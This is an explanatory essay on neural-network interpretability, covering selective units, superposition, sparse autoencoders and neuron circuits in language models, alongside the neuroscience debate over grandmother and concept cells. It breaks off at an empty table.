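These controls are better than those in most such studies. They show that the value entries matter a great deal for solving mathematics problems, but not that they matter because they carry an estimate of success. An entry that helped the model keep track of numbers could also predict success, and removing it would ruin the answers too.

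To test whether the damage was specific, the researchers zeroed the value entries in layer 2 and compared different tasks. Accuracy fell by 38 points on MATH500, 40 on simpler mathematics problems and 16 on science questions, but changed by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall. They interpret this as evidence that the entries are related to reward. However, the tasks also differ in answer length, so a general disturbance could produce the same pattern. If the damage caused a fatal error at 0.5% of tokens, a three-token answer would avoid one 98.5% of the time, but a 200-token solution would do so only 37% of the time.

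Xu and colleagues describe their causal evidence as preliminary. They note that the entries they selected may overlap with those that have unusually large activity, which many parts of a model rely on. In layer 2, separately zeroing several kinds of these high-activity entries lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points, so large activity alone doesn't explain the result in that layer. They did not run these controls in layer 5, where the damage was greatest.

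### Units for personality traits

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared what a probe decodes from a model's internal activity with what the model writes. They gave the model the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked it to name which of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, each one describes. The experiment therefore concerns how the model classifies statements about personality, not what personality it has.

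In Llama-3-8B, researchers ranked the MLP units by how well each separated statements about one trait from the rest. They then tried to make the model treat a statement about one trait as if it were about another by forcing the new trait's units to high values and the original trait's units to low values. They changed the top 30% of units for each trait, or about 4,300 units in a single layer.

Changing units in layer 16 made a probe reading that layer switch to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. The word the model wrote was harder to change, and changing layer 16 alone almost never produced the intended trait. Changing units throughout the model produced it at most about half the time, and the model often wrote "extraversion" when the target was another trait.

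The success with the probe was almost guaranteed, because the altered units write directly into the residual stream that the probe reads. The researchers also took the high and low values from the 60 statements they used for the test. They report no comparison with an equal number of random units, so it is unclear how much of the effect on the written answer depends on choosing selective ones. The gap between probe and output is still a useful warning, because anyone who tested only the probe would have concluded that these units control the model's judgement of personality, when changing that layer had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

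### Why the evidence for entity units is stronger

The entity study tested whether activating a unit could produce a particular correct answer, while the hallucination and value studies measured how much accuracy fell. Producing a particular correct answer is much better evidence about what a unit does, because many kinds of interference can make a model worse at mathematics, but very few would make it name the right spouse for an unnamed person.

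The control was also well matched, because the wrong unit came from the same search and stood for another entity. It recovered only 1.8%, which shows that strongly activating an arbitrary entity's unit is not enough. The random units in the hallucination study are a weaker comparison, because they may carry no information about the answer. Even so, they changed accuracy about as much as the selected units did.

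Entities are also easier to define than hallucinations. "Barack Obama" refers to the same person in every prompt, as a naked single in Sudoku is the same condition on every board. A hallucination is a mismatch between an answer and the world. If a model hallucinates for different reasons, it may have no internal state common to all of its hallucinations.

However, a clear definition is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also have to distinguish Obama from Trump, but in each model only five of the 200 entities passed both tests.

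## Is a single unit the right thing to look for, or a direction across many?

A search for single units can miss a feature that the network represents perfectly, as in the earlier example of two units that each mixed "on the ground" with "ball near". The same kind of mixture can hide shooting. Let *s* be 1 when a footballer is shooting and 0 otherwise, let *g* be 1 when the player is near the goal and 0 otherwise, and suppose the units hold

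*u*₁ = (*s* + *g*)/√2

*u*₂ = (*s* − *g*)/√2

| Situation | *s* | *g* | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the goal, not shooting | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Long shot | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Shot near the goal | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |

No threshold on either unit recovers *s* in all four situations. If the situations are equally common, the best threshold has a balanced accuracy of 0.75. But the direction in the last column equals *s* exactly.

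The opposite mistake is also possible. If the recorded players shoot only near the goal, a threshold of 1 on *u*₁ separates shooting perfectly from everything else, and a researcher would report a shooting unit although *u*₁ is an equal mixture of two features. The footballers' real shooting unit could also be such a mixture, and its activity during long shots would help to show whether it is.

### When the unit axes are special

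If the next layer only takes weighted sums, keeping *s* and *g* in separate units gives a network no advantage. Any weighted sum of *s* and *g* is also a weighted sum of *u*₁ and *u*₂, so rotating the activity and adjusting the next layer's weights to match leaves the output unchanged.

Operations that act on each unit separately, such as ReLU, break this symmetry. ReLU replaces negative activity with 0. If one unit holds *s* and another holds *g*, it changes nothing. In the rotated pair, it changes *u*₂ from −0.71 to 0 when the player is near the goal without shooting, so the value along the shooting direction rises from 0 to 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 would still separate shooting from not shooting, but the value no longer depends only on shooting.

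The gates of an LSTM have a similar effect. Suppose a shot has ended and the network must erase *s* while keeping *g*. With separate units, it sets one forget gate to 0 and leaves the other at 1. No setting of the two forget gates can do this for the rotated pair, because each unit carries both signals, so the network would have to write a correction through the input gates. This is some reason to expect recurrent agents to use separate units for features that start and stop at different times.

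One should expect entries in a transformer's residual stream, such as the "value neurons" that seemed to predict success, to line up with features less often than MLP units do. Layers read the stream through weighted sums and write to it by addition, and the usual normalisation divides by its overall length, so rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the network's computation essentially unchanged. Training can still favour individual entries over other directions, partly because common training algorithms adjust the step size for each weight separately.

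In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the axes that an architecture favours a privileged basis. They measured how much this basis matters in Llama 3.1 8B by looking for circuits, or sets of parts, that account for how the model chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". Circuits made of MLP units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP's output. The units' activity comes straight after a unit-by-unit operation, whereas the output entries are only weighted sums of those units.

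### Random directions and rotated classifiers

Early evidence from image classifiers was mixed on whether single units are more meaningful than random directions. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that produced the highest activity in a unit or along a random direction. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit, which suggested that units had no special role. In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared the places where a unit was active with regions of images that people had labelled with concepts. When they applied a random rotation to a layer's activity, which preserved all the information, fewer concepts had a matching unit.

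The different measures may explain much of this disagreement. People can find something in common among almost any handful of images, while Bau and colleagues required a match with a labelled concept. Their result is the better evidence, and it fits the later finding by Zhou and colleagues that removing single units damaged particular classes more than removing random directions did. But random directions are a weak comparison, so this finding doesn't show that single units are better than the best directions.

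### More features than units

The rotated pair stores two features in two units, so the right choice of axes separates the features completely. When a network stores more features than it has units, their directions overlap, and no choice of axes can separate them all completely. This overlapping storage is called superposition.

The simplest case is a single unit that stores two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each independently on (1) with probability *p* and otherwise off (0). The unit's value is *x*₁ − *x*₂. A later layer reads the first feature as ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and the second as ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Both readings are correct unless both features are on, in which case they cancel and both readings are 0. The total expected squared error is therefore 2*p*².

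Alternatively, the unit could store only *x*₁. The network's best output for *x*₂ is then its average, *p*, which gives an expected error of *p*(1 − *p*). Sharing the unit is better when *p* is below 1/3. If each feature is on 1% of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.0002 and the dedicated unit gives 0.0099, about 50 times as much. If each is on half the time, the dedicated unit is better, with an error of 0.25 against 0.5.

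*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied the general problem by training small networks to compress many features into fewer units and then reconstruct them. One experiment, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* retells for general readers, had 400 features and 30 units. When features were usually active, the networks represented some with one dimension each and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. The ReLU used in reconstruction also matters, because without it the value of *x*₂ reconstructed from the shared unit would be −1 whenever only *x*₁ was active.

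On this account, a feature like "on the ground" is a good candidate for its own dimension because it is common and affects almost every movement. Whether that dimension coincides with a single unit depends instead on operations such as gates and ReLU.

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic units, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A unit in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

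But units can be polysemantic without superposition. In the rotated pair, each unit responds to both features, although there are only two to store. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that a network's concepts may be unfamiliar to us. For example, a researcher who knows little thermodynamics might not see what the inputs that activate a direction for entropy have in common.

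### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It is a small network that learns, from recordings of another network's activity, to rebuild each recording out of a few items from a large dictionary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used published autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 dictionary items, called latents, for each of 26 layers. Roughly 100 latents per layer are active at a time. In the basic version, for a recorded list of activities **x**,

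latents **f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

reconstruction **x̂** = *W*_d **f** + **b**

and training minimises

squared length of (**x** − **x̂**) + λ × sum of the latents

Each latent has its own direction, a column of *W*_d with length 1, and λ sets the price of using latents.

For a long shot, both units in the rotated pair have an activity of 0.71. Rebuilding these activities with one latent per unit takes a total latent activity of 1.41, whereas rebuilding them with a single latent along the shooting direction takes 1. The penalty is therefore lower for the shooting direction than for the unit axes, which is what a researcher would want.

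A shot near the goal has activities of 1.41 and 0. Rebuilding these from the "shooting" and "near goal" latents incurs a penalty of 2, while using a single latent along *u*₁ incurs only 1.41. An autoencoder with a spare latent can therefore reduce its penalty by learning three latents: one for long shots, one for being near the goal without shooting, and one for shots near the goal. It then reconstructs the activity perfectly, but no latent represents shooting in general. Arora and colleagues count such splitting and absorption of features among the drawbacks of learned directions, along with the activity that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

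Autoencoders also need the untrained baseline discussed earlier for selective units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that autoencoders can yield plausible features from networks with random weights, possibly because the input already has a sparse structure that random weights largely preserve.

### Autoencoders, probes and circuits

If a researcher already has labels for a feature, a simple probe often detects it better than an autoencoder does. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, cite results in which autoencoders did worse than linear probes, and Arora and colleagues also note that supervised methods often beat autoencoders. Probes have an advantage because they learn one feature from labelled examples, while an autoencoder has to divide its latents among everything in the activity. The comparison is weak evidence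 of how well autoencoders find features that nobody thought to label.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose single units without training, based on what activated them and what they added to the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the units to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

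For circuits, units now match learned directions in at least one standard test. Arora and colleagues kept a chosen set of units or latents intact, fixed the others at their means, and measured how far the model still preferred the correct verb:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with everything ablated) / (preference of the full model − preference with everything ablated)

A circuit of about 200 MLP units had a faithfulness close to 1, and circuits made of autoencoder latents were no smaller. Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers used the MLP's output instead of its units and estimated each unit's influence less accurately. But the sentences followed fixed templates, and two circuits of equal size may not be equally easy to understand.

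Arora and colleagues also traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 influential units, then hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Rescaling the activity of just one unit in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the unit influences the answer, but the role of the 234 units they did not pick remains unclear.

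In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded which MLP units in Llama-3.1-8B were influential together across 10 million prompts and grouped them automatically, without choosing behaviours in advance. One group of six units, each in a different layer, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities stay the same. Zeroing the six units gave a median of 4.99. Zeroing the rest of those six MLP layers, except for four units that are influential on a large share of all prompts, gave 0.053.

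Looking for a single "an" unit would be misleading here. One unit in layer 14 restores most of the effect when the other five units and the rest of those layers are zeroed, but removing that unit from the full group barely matters because the others compensate. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one of the units raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

On 10.3% of new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group of at most 128 units that was necessary and sufficient within at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The other prompts may depend on representations spread across more units, or the search may have missed smaller groups that do exist.

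### Does a typical unit have one job?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In a well-known example, an image classifier seemed to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog units, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata, who helped to find that circuit, now reports that no later unit uses the combination. He also argues that many units come to respond to odd mixtures of inputs because their roles gradually expand. For example, a unit for the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

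In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of unit "poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's activity) have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how one counts weak activity and what one treats as a single thing. In the rotated example, *u*₁ has one job if "attacking" counts as a single concept, and two if "shooting" and "near the goal" are separate.

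A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of units, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would be active in a passage, when the alternatives were random text.

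Random text is an easy comparison, though, so a description such as "politics" could pass this test even if the unit responds only to one politician. The ablation shows that the model relies mostly on a few strongly active units for each token, as a sparse code requires, but it doesn't show that each of those units has one meaning. Superposition also works best when features are rarely active, so sparse activity doesn't rule it out.

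inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 models, asking what share of units each model needs if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many units, so the number it needs per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion, while a full account of any one prediction involves more units.

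A unit can also have many triggers but a single effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit looks polysemantic if judged by its triggers, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. In the sampled cases, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Yet making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, so each unit can have an interpretable role while the fact is distributed across many of them.

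### Training with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train networks so that units are more likely to have one meaning. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also required about three-quarters of the activities to be zero.

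Limiting the number of nonzero weights makes the unit axes special even in the residual stream. Reading *s* takes one weight if it has its own unit and two if it is spread across the rotated pair. A tight limit therefore favours networks that keep variables in separate units rather than mixing them.

The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with similar overall performance. To close a quotation in Python, for example, a network has to use the same type of mark that opened it. One unit was positive for both single and double quotation marks, and another was positive for double and negative for single. An attention head used the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Keeping the circuit and fixing everything else in the network at its mean value preserved performance on such tasks, while removing the circuit severely damaged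 performance.

Only some of the units and other circuit parts kept a single meaning across the whole training distribution. In more complex tasks, the networks still spread concepts over several units that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, or that their networks were too narrow to avoid it.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights in transformers where most weights are zero. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when the weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. In the fairest comparison, between two networks with the same architecture and the same training stories, they found reliable rules for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse network and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Even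 in the sparse network, they found no reliable rule for most of the nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still hard to keep such networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Testing whether a network uses a direction

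A feature can be perfectly readable from a direction that has no effect on behaviour, just as it can from a single unit. To test whether a direction is necessary, an experimenter removes the activity along it and leaves the rest unchanged. In the rotated pair, this erases *s* and preserves *g*, although it changes both units. Zeroing *u*₁ instead would disturb both features, so the experimenter might blame the loss of *s* for a mistake that the loss of *g* caused.

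Experimenters test sufficiency by adding the direction to the model's activity. Wu and colleagues built a direction for Paris by averaging a model's activity over sentences about Paris and subtracting its average over neutral ones. Their test required that adding the Paris direction make words for Paris more likely relative to words for Tokyo, that adding the Tokyo direction do the reverse, and that adding random directions do neither. They chose the layer and strength using some concepts and tested them on others. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 71% to 100% of 24 concepts passed.

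A direction found by subtracting averages can also include a confound. Suppose every recorded shot happened near the goal, and the player was near the goal in 20% of other moments. The difference between the averages would contain the shooting direction at full strength and the "near goal" direction at 0.8 of full strength. If adding this difference made a player shoot, either signal could be the cause. As with single units, comparing only moments near the goal would separate them.

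## What do selective units show about local and distributed coding?

Neuroscientists were arguing about highly selective cells decades before researchers found a unit selective for shooting in a simulated footballer. Both sides accept that such cells exist, but they disagree about what a selective cell shows about the code it is part of. Most of their arguments also apply to trained networks.

### Cells that stand for one thing

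In 1967, the neuroscientist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic" cells, each responding to something complex, such as a face. Around 1969, Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT a joke about a surgeon who cures a man's obsession with his mother by removing every cell that responds to her. The surgeon has to remove several thousand cells, not just one, and then moves on to grandmother cells. The term "grandmother cell" remained in use, mostly as a label for an idea that few people wanted to defend.

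Horace Barlow's *Single units and sensation* (1972) made the more moderate proposal that only a small proportion of neurons are active at the highest levels of the brain, but that "each of these says a lot when it is active". Single neurons are meaningful in this sparse code, but it does not assign one neuron to each thing.

In *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, Page (2000) defended models with local representations, which he calls localist. Such models can also contain distributed representations. For example, a model of reading could represent each word with one unit and sounds with patterns over many units. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, Page (2017) specifies that in a localist model, every familiar member of some class, such as every known face, has at least one unit that responds most strongly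 to it. That unit may have copies, and it may respond more weakly to similar things.

In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), Jeffrey Bowers used those weaker responses to distinguish what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. In a classic model of reading, the printed word "blur" strongly activates its own unit and partly activates the unit for "blue". Bowers held that the "blue" unit responds to both words but codes only for "blue".

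Page used the same idea against a well-known argument for distributed coding. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 neurons in the temporal cortex of macaques looking at faces. They estimated that the activity of *N* neurons is enough to tell apart about 3 × 2^(0.4*N*) faces with 50% accuracy, which gives 12 faces for five neurons and 48 for ten. They reasoned that with one dedicated neuron per face, the number would grow only in proportion to *N*, so the code had to be "truly distributed".

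Page replied that dedicated neurons would produce the same growth if they responded weakly to similar faces. His grandmother and great-aunt looked alike, so a cell dedicated to his great-aunt would respond more to a picture of his grandmother than to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell would therefore help to distinguish his grandmother from the wrestler, although it codes for neither. Each extra cell adds some information in this way, and Page reproduced the pattern in a simulated network with local units for faces. An improvement in a classifier's accuracy as more units are included is therefore weak evidence of a distributed code, in monkeys or in agents.

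### Concept cells in the human brain

The most striking selective cells were recorded in people. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Their eight patients had severe epilepsy and had electrodes implanted to find where their seizures began. In a first session, the patients saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and the researchers noted which pictures triggered a response. In a second session, the patients saw three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had triggered one.

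A response had to exceed the cell's usual activity by five standard deviations. Some recorded signals came from single neurons and others from small groups of neurons that the electrode could not separate.

| Signals in the second sessions | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Recorded | 993 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 |
| Responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing | 51 |
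| Responded consistently to two people or things | 8 (of the 51) |
| Responded to a person or thing and to its written name | 8 (of the 132) |

One neuron responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and hardly at all to the other 80. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

To count as consistent, a signal had to separate the pictures of one person or thing from the rest better than it separated any of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. This test is fairly easy. A neuron that responded to a hairstyle might pass it, because seven pictures of one actress also look more alike than seven random pictures. The eight signals that responded to written names are the best evidence that some of these cells respond to who is in the picture rather than to how the picture looks,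 because a hairstyle can't explain a response to a name.

These cells may still respond to other things. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a neuron that fired 45% of its spikes in response to a picture of Stonehenge and the rest during the other 11 pictures and the gaps between trials.

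Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells, partly because they had so quickly found pictures that the neurons responded to. If each neuron responded to only one thing, researchers with half an hour and fewer than a hundred pictures should almost never find it.

### Estimating responses to things nobody showed

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this reasoning to make an estimate from 34 sessions with 11 patients. Sessions averaged 42 signals and 88 pictures. If each neuron responded to exactly one of 10,000 familiar things, a session would yield about 42 × 88 / 10,000 = 0.4 responsive neurons. The actual average was 7.9.

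Let *a* be the share of all familiar things to which a neuron responds. Waydo and colleagues began by treating every value of *a* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a neuron responds to *s* of *S* pictures, Bayes' rule then makes the probability of each value proportional to

*a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*)

The average of this distribution is (*s* + 1)/(*S* + 2). For a neuron that responded to one picture in 100, the average is 2/102, or about 2%. For a neuron that responded to none, it is still about 1%, because the things it responds to may not have been among the pictures.

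Treating each silent neuron separately like this overestimates *a*, so they extended the calculation to all the neurons in a session at once. They concluded that *a* is most likely between 0.2% and 1%, with an average of 0.54% under their stricter definition of a response. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. If the medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, each thing activates about five million of them.

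The estimate may be too low, because some of the silent neurons may have nothing to do with recognising things. Leaving out half of them raises the average from 0.54% to 0.9%. But electrodes miss neurons that never fire, and the researchers chose pictures that the patients knew well, both of which raise the estimate. Waydo and colleagues think these upward biases matter more, so they treat their figure as an upper bound.

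Their check also showed that the model, with *a* at 0.54%, predicts 15.9 responsive neurons in a typical session, twice the number they found. But the neurons responded to nearly as many different pictures as expected (16.4 against 17.9), so each responsive neuron responded to about twice as many as the model predicted. The most likely reason is that *a* differs between neurons, whereas the model gives them all the same value. If so, the range of 50 to 150 is an average over neurons that respond to many things and neurons that respond to few, and a small number could respond to only one.

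Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that he had misread the estimate. If a neuron responds to 0.2% of all things and that 0.2% is a single thing, there can be only 500 things in total, which is far too few.

### The case for distributed codes

Plaut and McClelland base their own case on the 1986 definition by Hinton and colleagues, which says that a code is local or distributed only relative to a set of things. The model of reading mentioned above has a layer with one unit for each letter in each position. This layer is local for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit is active for many words.

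Plaut and McClelland then ask which things should have their own units. People can recognise a slice of toast they have never seen before, so recognition must depend on experience with other slices. A single unit for toast would not distinguish white from brown, or buttered from dry. Adding units for the varieties doesn't solve the problem, since there will always be a further difference that sometimes matters. In a distributed code, similar slices have similar patterns, and the differences between the patterns can preserve whatever distinctions experience has made useful.

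In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers proposes that one unit at the top of the visual system could stand for tulips in general, while activity across the lower levels conveys what a particular tulip looks like. He accepts that the brain doesn't have enough neurons to give every possible face its own, but his theory covers only familiar things. *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells* argues that most of the evidence against the theory comes from tests with unfamiliar things.

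This is a fair defence, but it means accepting that much of what a person sees is represented in a distributed code. Plaut and McClelland, on the other side, concede that their approach has never required dense patterns or uninterpretable units, and they expect sparser activity in tasks such as recognising words and faces, where similar inputs need different responses. Both theories can therefore fit the same recordings, since the local theory allows many copies of a unit and graded responses, and the distributed theory allows sparse patterns.

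Damage to a brain or network does not clearly offer a better test. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2023) argues that if grandmother cells mattered, some patients should lose only the ability to recognise one particular face, and it reports finding no such cases. But Page and Bowers both allow for scattered copies of each cell, which would survive most local injuries. The same paper describes a network that learned to tell trees from non-trees and did so equally well after some of its category-specific units were removed. That result would also be expected if other units had the same role.

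Another argument for distributed codes comes from neurons that respond to combinations, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In the earlier two-unit code, no weighted sum of P and Q could separate dribbling (0 1) and shooting (1 0) from running (0 0) and lying on the ground (1 1). With a third unit, R, that is on only when P and Q are both on, a single layer of weights can separate them, because P + Q − 2R is 1 for dribbling and shooting and 0 for running and lying on the ground.

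Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, found many such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys remembering sequences of objects. The mixed responses gave the population a wide variety of activity patterns, which collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that neurons with no simple label can matter to performance.

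Unit R also shows how easily local and distributed codes can look alike. It responds to a mixture of P and Q, yet it perfectly separates lying on the ground from the other three behaviours. The full code for lying on the ground is the pattern 1 1 1 across all three units, and a reader could recognise the behaviour from P and Q alone.

### What 44 features can rule out

Liu and colleagues tested the footballers' hidden state on 44 features, so one could apply the formula for concept cells to the shooting unit. The search guarantees that the chosen unit responds to shooting, so only the other 43 features are real tests. If the unit separated none of them, the average estimate for *a* would be 1/45, or about 2%, with a 5% chance that the true share is above 6.6%. Of 1,000 other features that one might define for a football match, the unit would then probably separate about 20, and possibly more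 than 60.

These numbers are only a rough guide. The features are not a random sample, because researchers choose things they can name. Some features overlap, such as passes of different minimum lengths. There is also no agreed number of features in a football match to compare with the 10,000 to 30,000 things that a person recognises.

Units can be tested against a much broader range of situations in the agents than in the patients. A patient sees about 90 pictures out of everything he or she knows, while 512 recorded games contain most of what the player normally encounters, whether or not anyone has labelled it. A unit that is active only during shots in those games did not respond to nearly everything else in ordinary play. Researchers may not be able to name a unit's other responses using the list of 44 features, but the unexplained activity would still appear in the recording. The games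 can't test the unit's response to anything that never happens in play, or separate its response to a shot from its response to something that always happens with one.

The units found so far are not that selective. A flag unit could also respond to some rare event and still pass the 97% test, because the test allows some errors.

### Why training might produce selective units

Plaut and McClelland (2000), in an early reply to Page titled *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, objected to models in which the researcher decides what each unit stands for. They preferred to let learning find the representations. Trained networks are useful evidence because they learn their representations, which sometimes include selective units.

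In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) argue that short-term memory is one cause of selective units. For example, a network might represent four words as patterns over four units, and hold two words in memory by adding their patterns.

| Word | Distributed code | Local code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| dog | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
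| sun | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| pen | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 |

In the distributed code, the patterns for "cat" and "dog" add up to 1 1 1 1, and so do the patterns for "sun" and "pen", so you can't tell from the sum which pair the network is representing. Researchers call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe. In the local code, the sums are 1 1 0 0 and 0 0 1 1, so you can tell the pairs apart. "Superposition" here means adding patterns together, whereas earlier it meant storing more features than there are units.

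Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 200 hidden units to repeat made-up three-letter words, counting some pairs, such as "oo", as one letter. There were 30 letters and 1,000 possible words. The network learned either single words or lists of up to nine, from a vocabulary of either 30 or 300 words. The researchers measured a unit's selectivity for a letter as its lowest activity for any word with that letter minus its highest activity for any word without it.

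| Training | Recall of new words | Units with selectivity of at least 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single words, vocabulary of 30 | 81% | 0 |
| Single words, vocabulary of 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists, vocabulary of 30 | Very poor | 0 |
| Lists, vocabulary of 300 | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

They argue that, with 30 words, the network can resolve an ambiguous sum by settling on the likeliest combination of trained words, so it fails on new ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fit each sum, so the network has to keep the letters apart. Task difficulty doesn't seem to produce the selective units. When they made single words harder to learn by cutting the hidden units to as few as ten, training took up to 10 million trials but still produced no units above 0.5. An earlier study by the group, *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), also found selective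 units in a network that had to hold several words at once, but not their order.

The selective units stood for letters, so by Plaut and McClelland's reasoning the code was still distributed for words. The network's inputs and outputs also had one unit per letter, which may have made letter units easier to learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks trained on single words had the same inputs and outputs. But one of the networks that Bowers and colleagues cite as further support learned no selective units, and it had both a small vocabulary and distributed input patterns. Either could be why it learned none.

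They also removed selective units one at a time. Removing one of the 29 units that became more active for a particular letter made the network fail on an average of 25% of words with that letter and almost none of the others. Removing the more selective units did less damage on average. The 14 units with selectivity of at least 0.5 caused failures on 16% of the relevant words when removed, against 33% for the 15 less selective ones. Removing the most selective unit, at 0.99 for the letter "i", caused no failures, while removing a second "i" unit, at 0.42, caused failure on every word with an "i".

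A duplicate may explain why losing the first "i" unit did no harm, but the letter "x" had only one selective unit, and the network still recalled every word with an "x" after losing that unit. It must therefore also have represented "x" in some less selective way. Bowers and colleagues ran these tests on single words, where there is no ambiguity to resolve. The units might matter more when the network is holding a list, the condition that supposedly produced them.

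Footballers also have to represent several things at once, such as being on the ground while the ball is near. Overlapping patterns can do this without ambiguity. The earlier pair of units mixed shooting with being near the goal, but adding the two features caused no confusion because they lay along separate directions. The memory argument therefore explains why features that occur together need separable directions. Explaining why a feature would end up in a single unit also requires something that acts on units separately, such as the gates of an LSTM.

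The argument fits the finding that image classifiers can learn well with very little selectivity, since they process one image at a time and hold nothing in memory. In the capture-the-flag agent, a single unit came to represent a feature that had been distributed. The argument could also fit this result if the agent had to keep track of more things as it improved, but nobody has measured whether it did.

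### From one selective unit to a local code

Unit R perfectly separates lying on the ground from everything else, yet the code for that behaviour is distributed. So finding one unit that separates shooting is not enough to show that shooting is coded locally. Researchers would need further facts about the agents, and they know few of them.

| Fact needed | Footballers | Capture-the-flag agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
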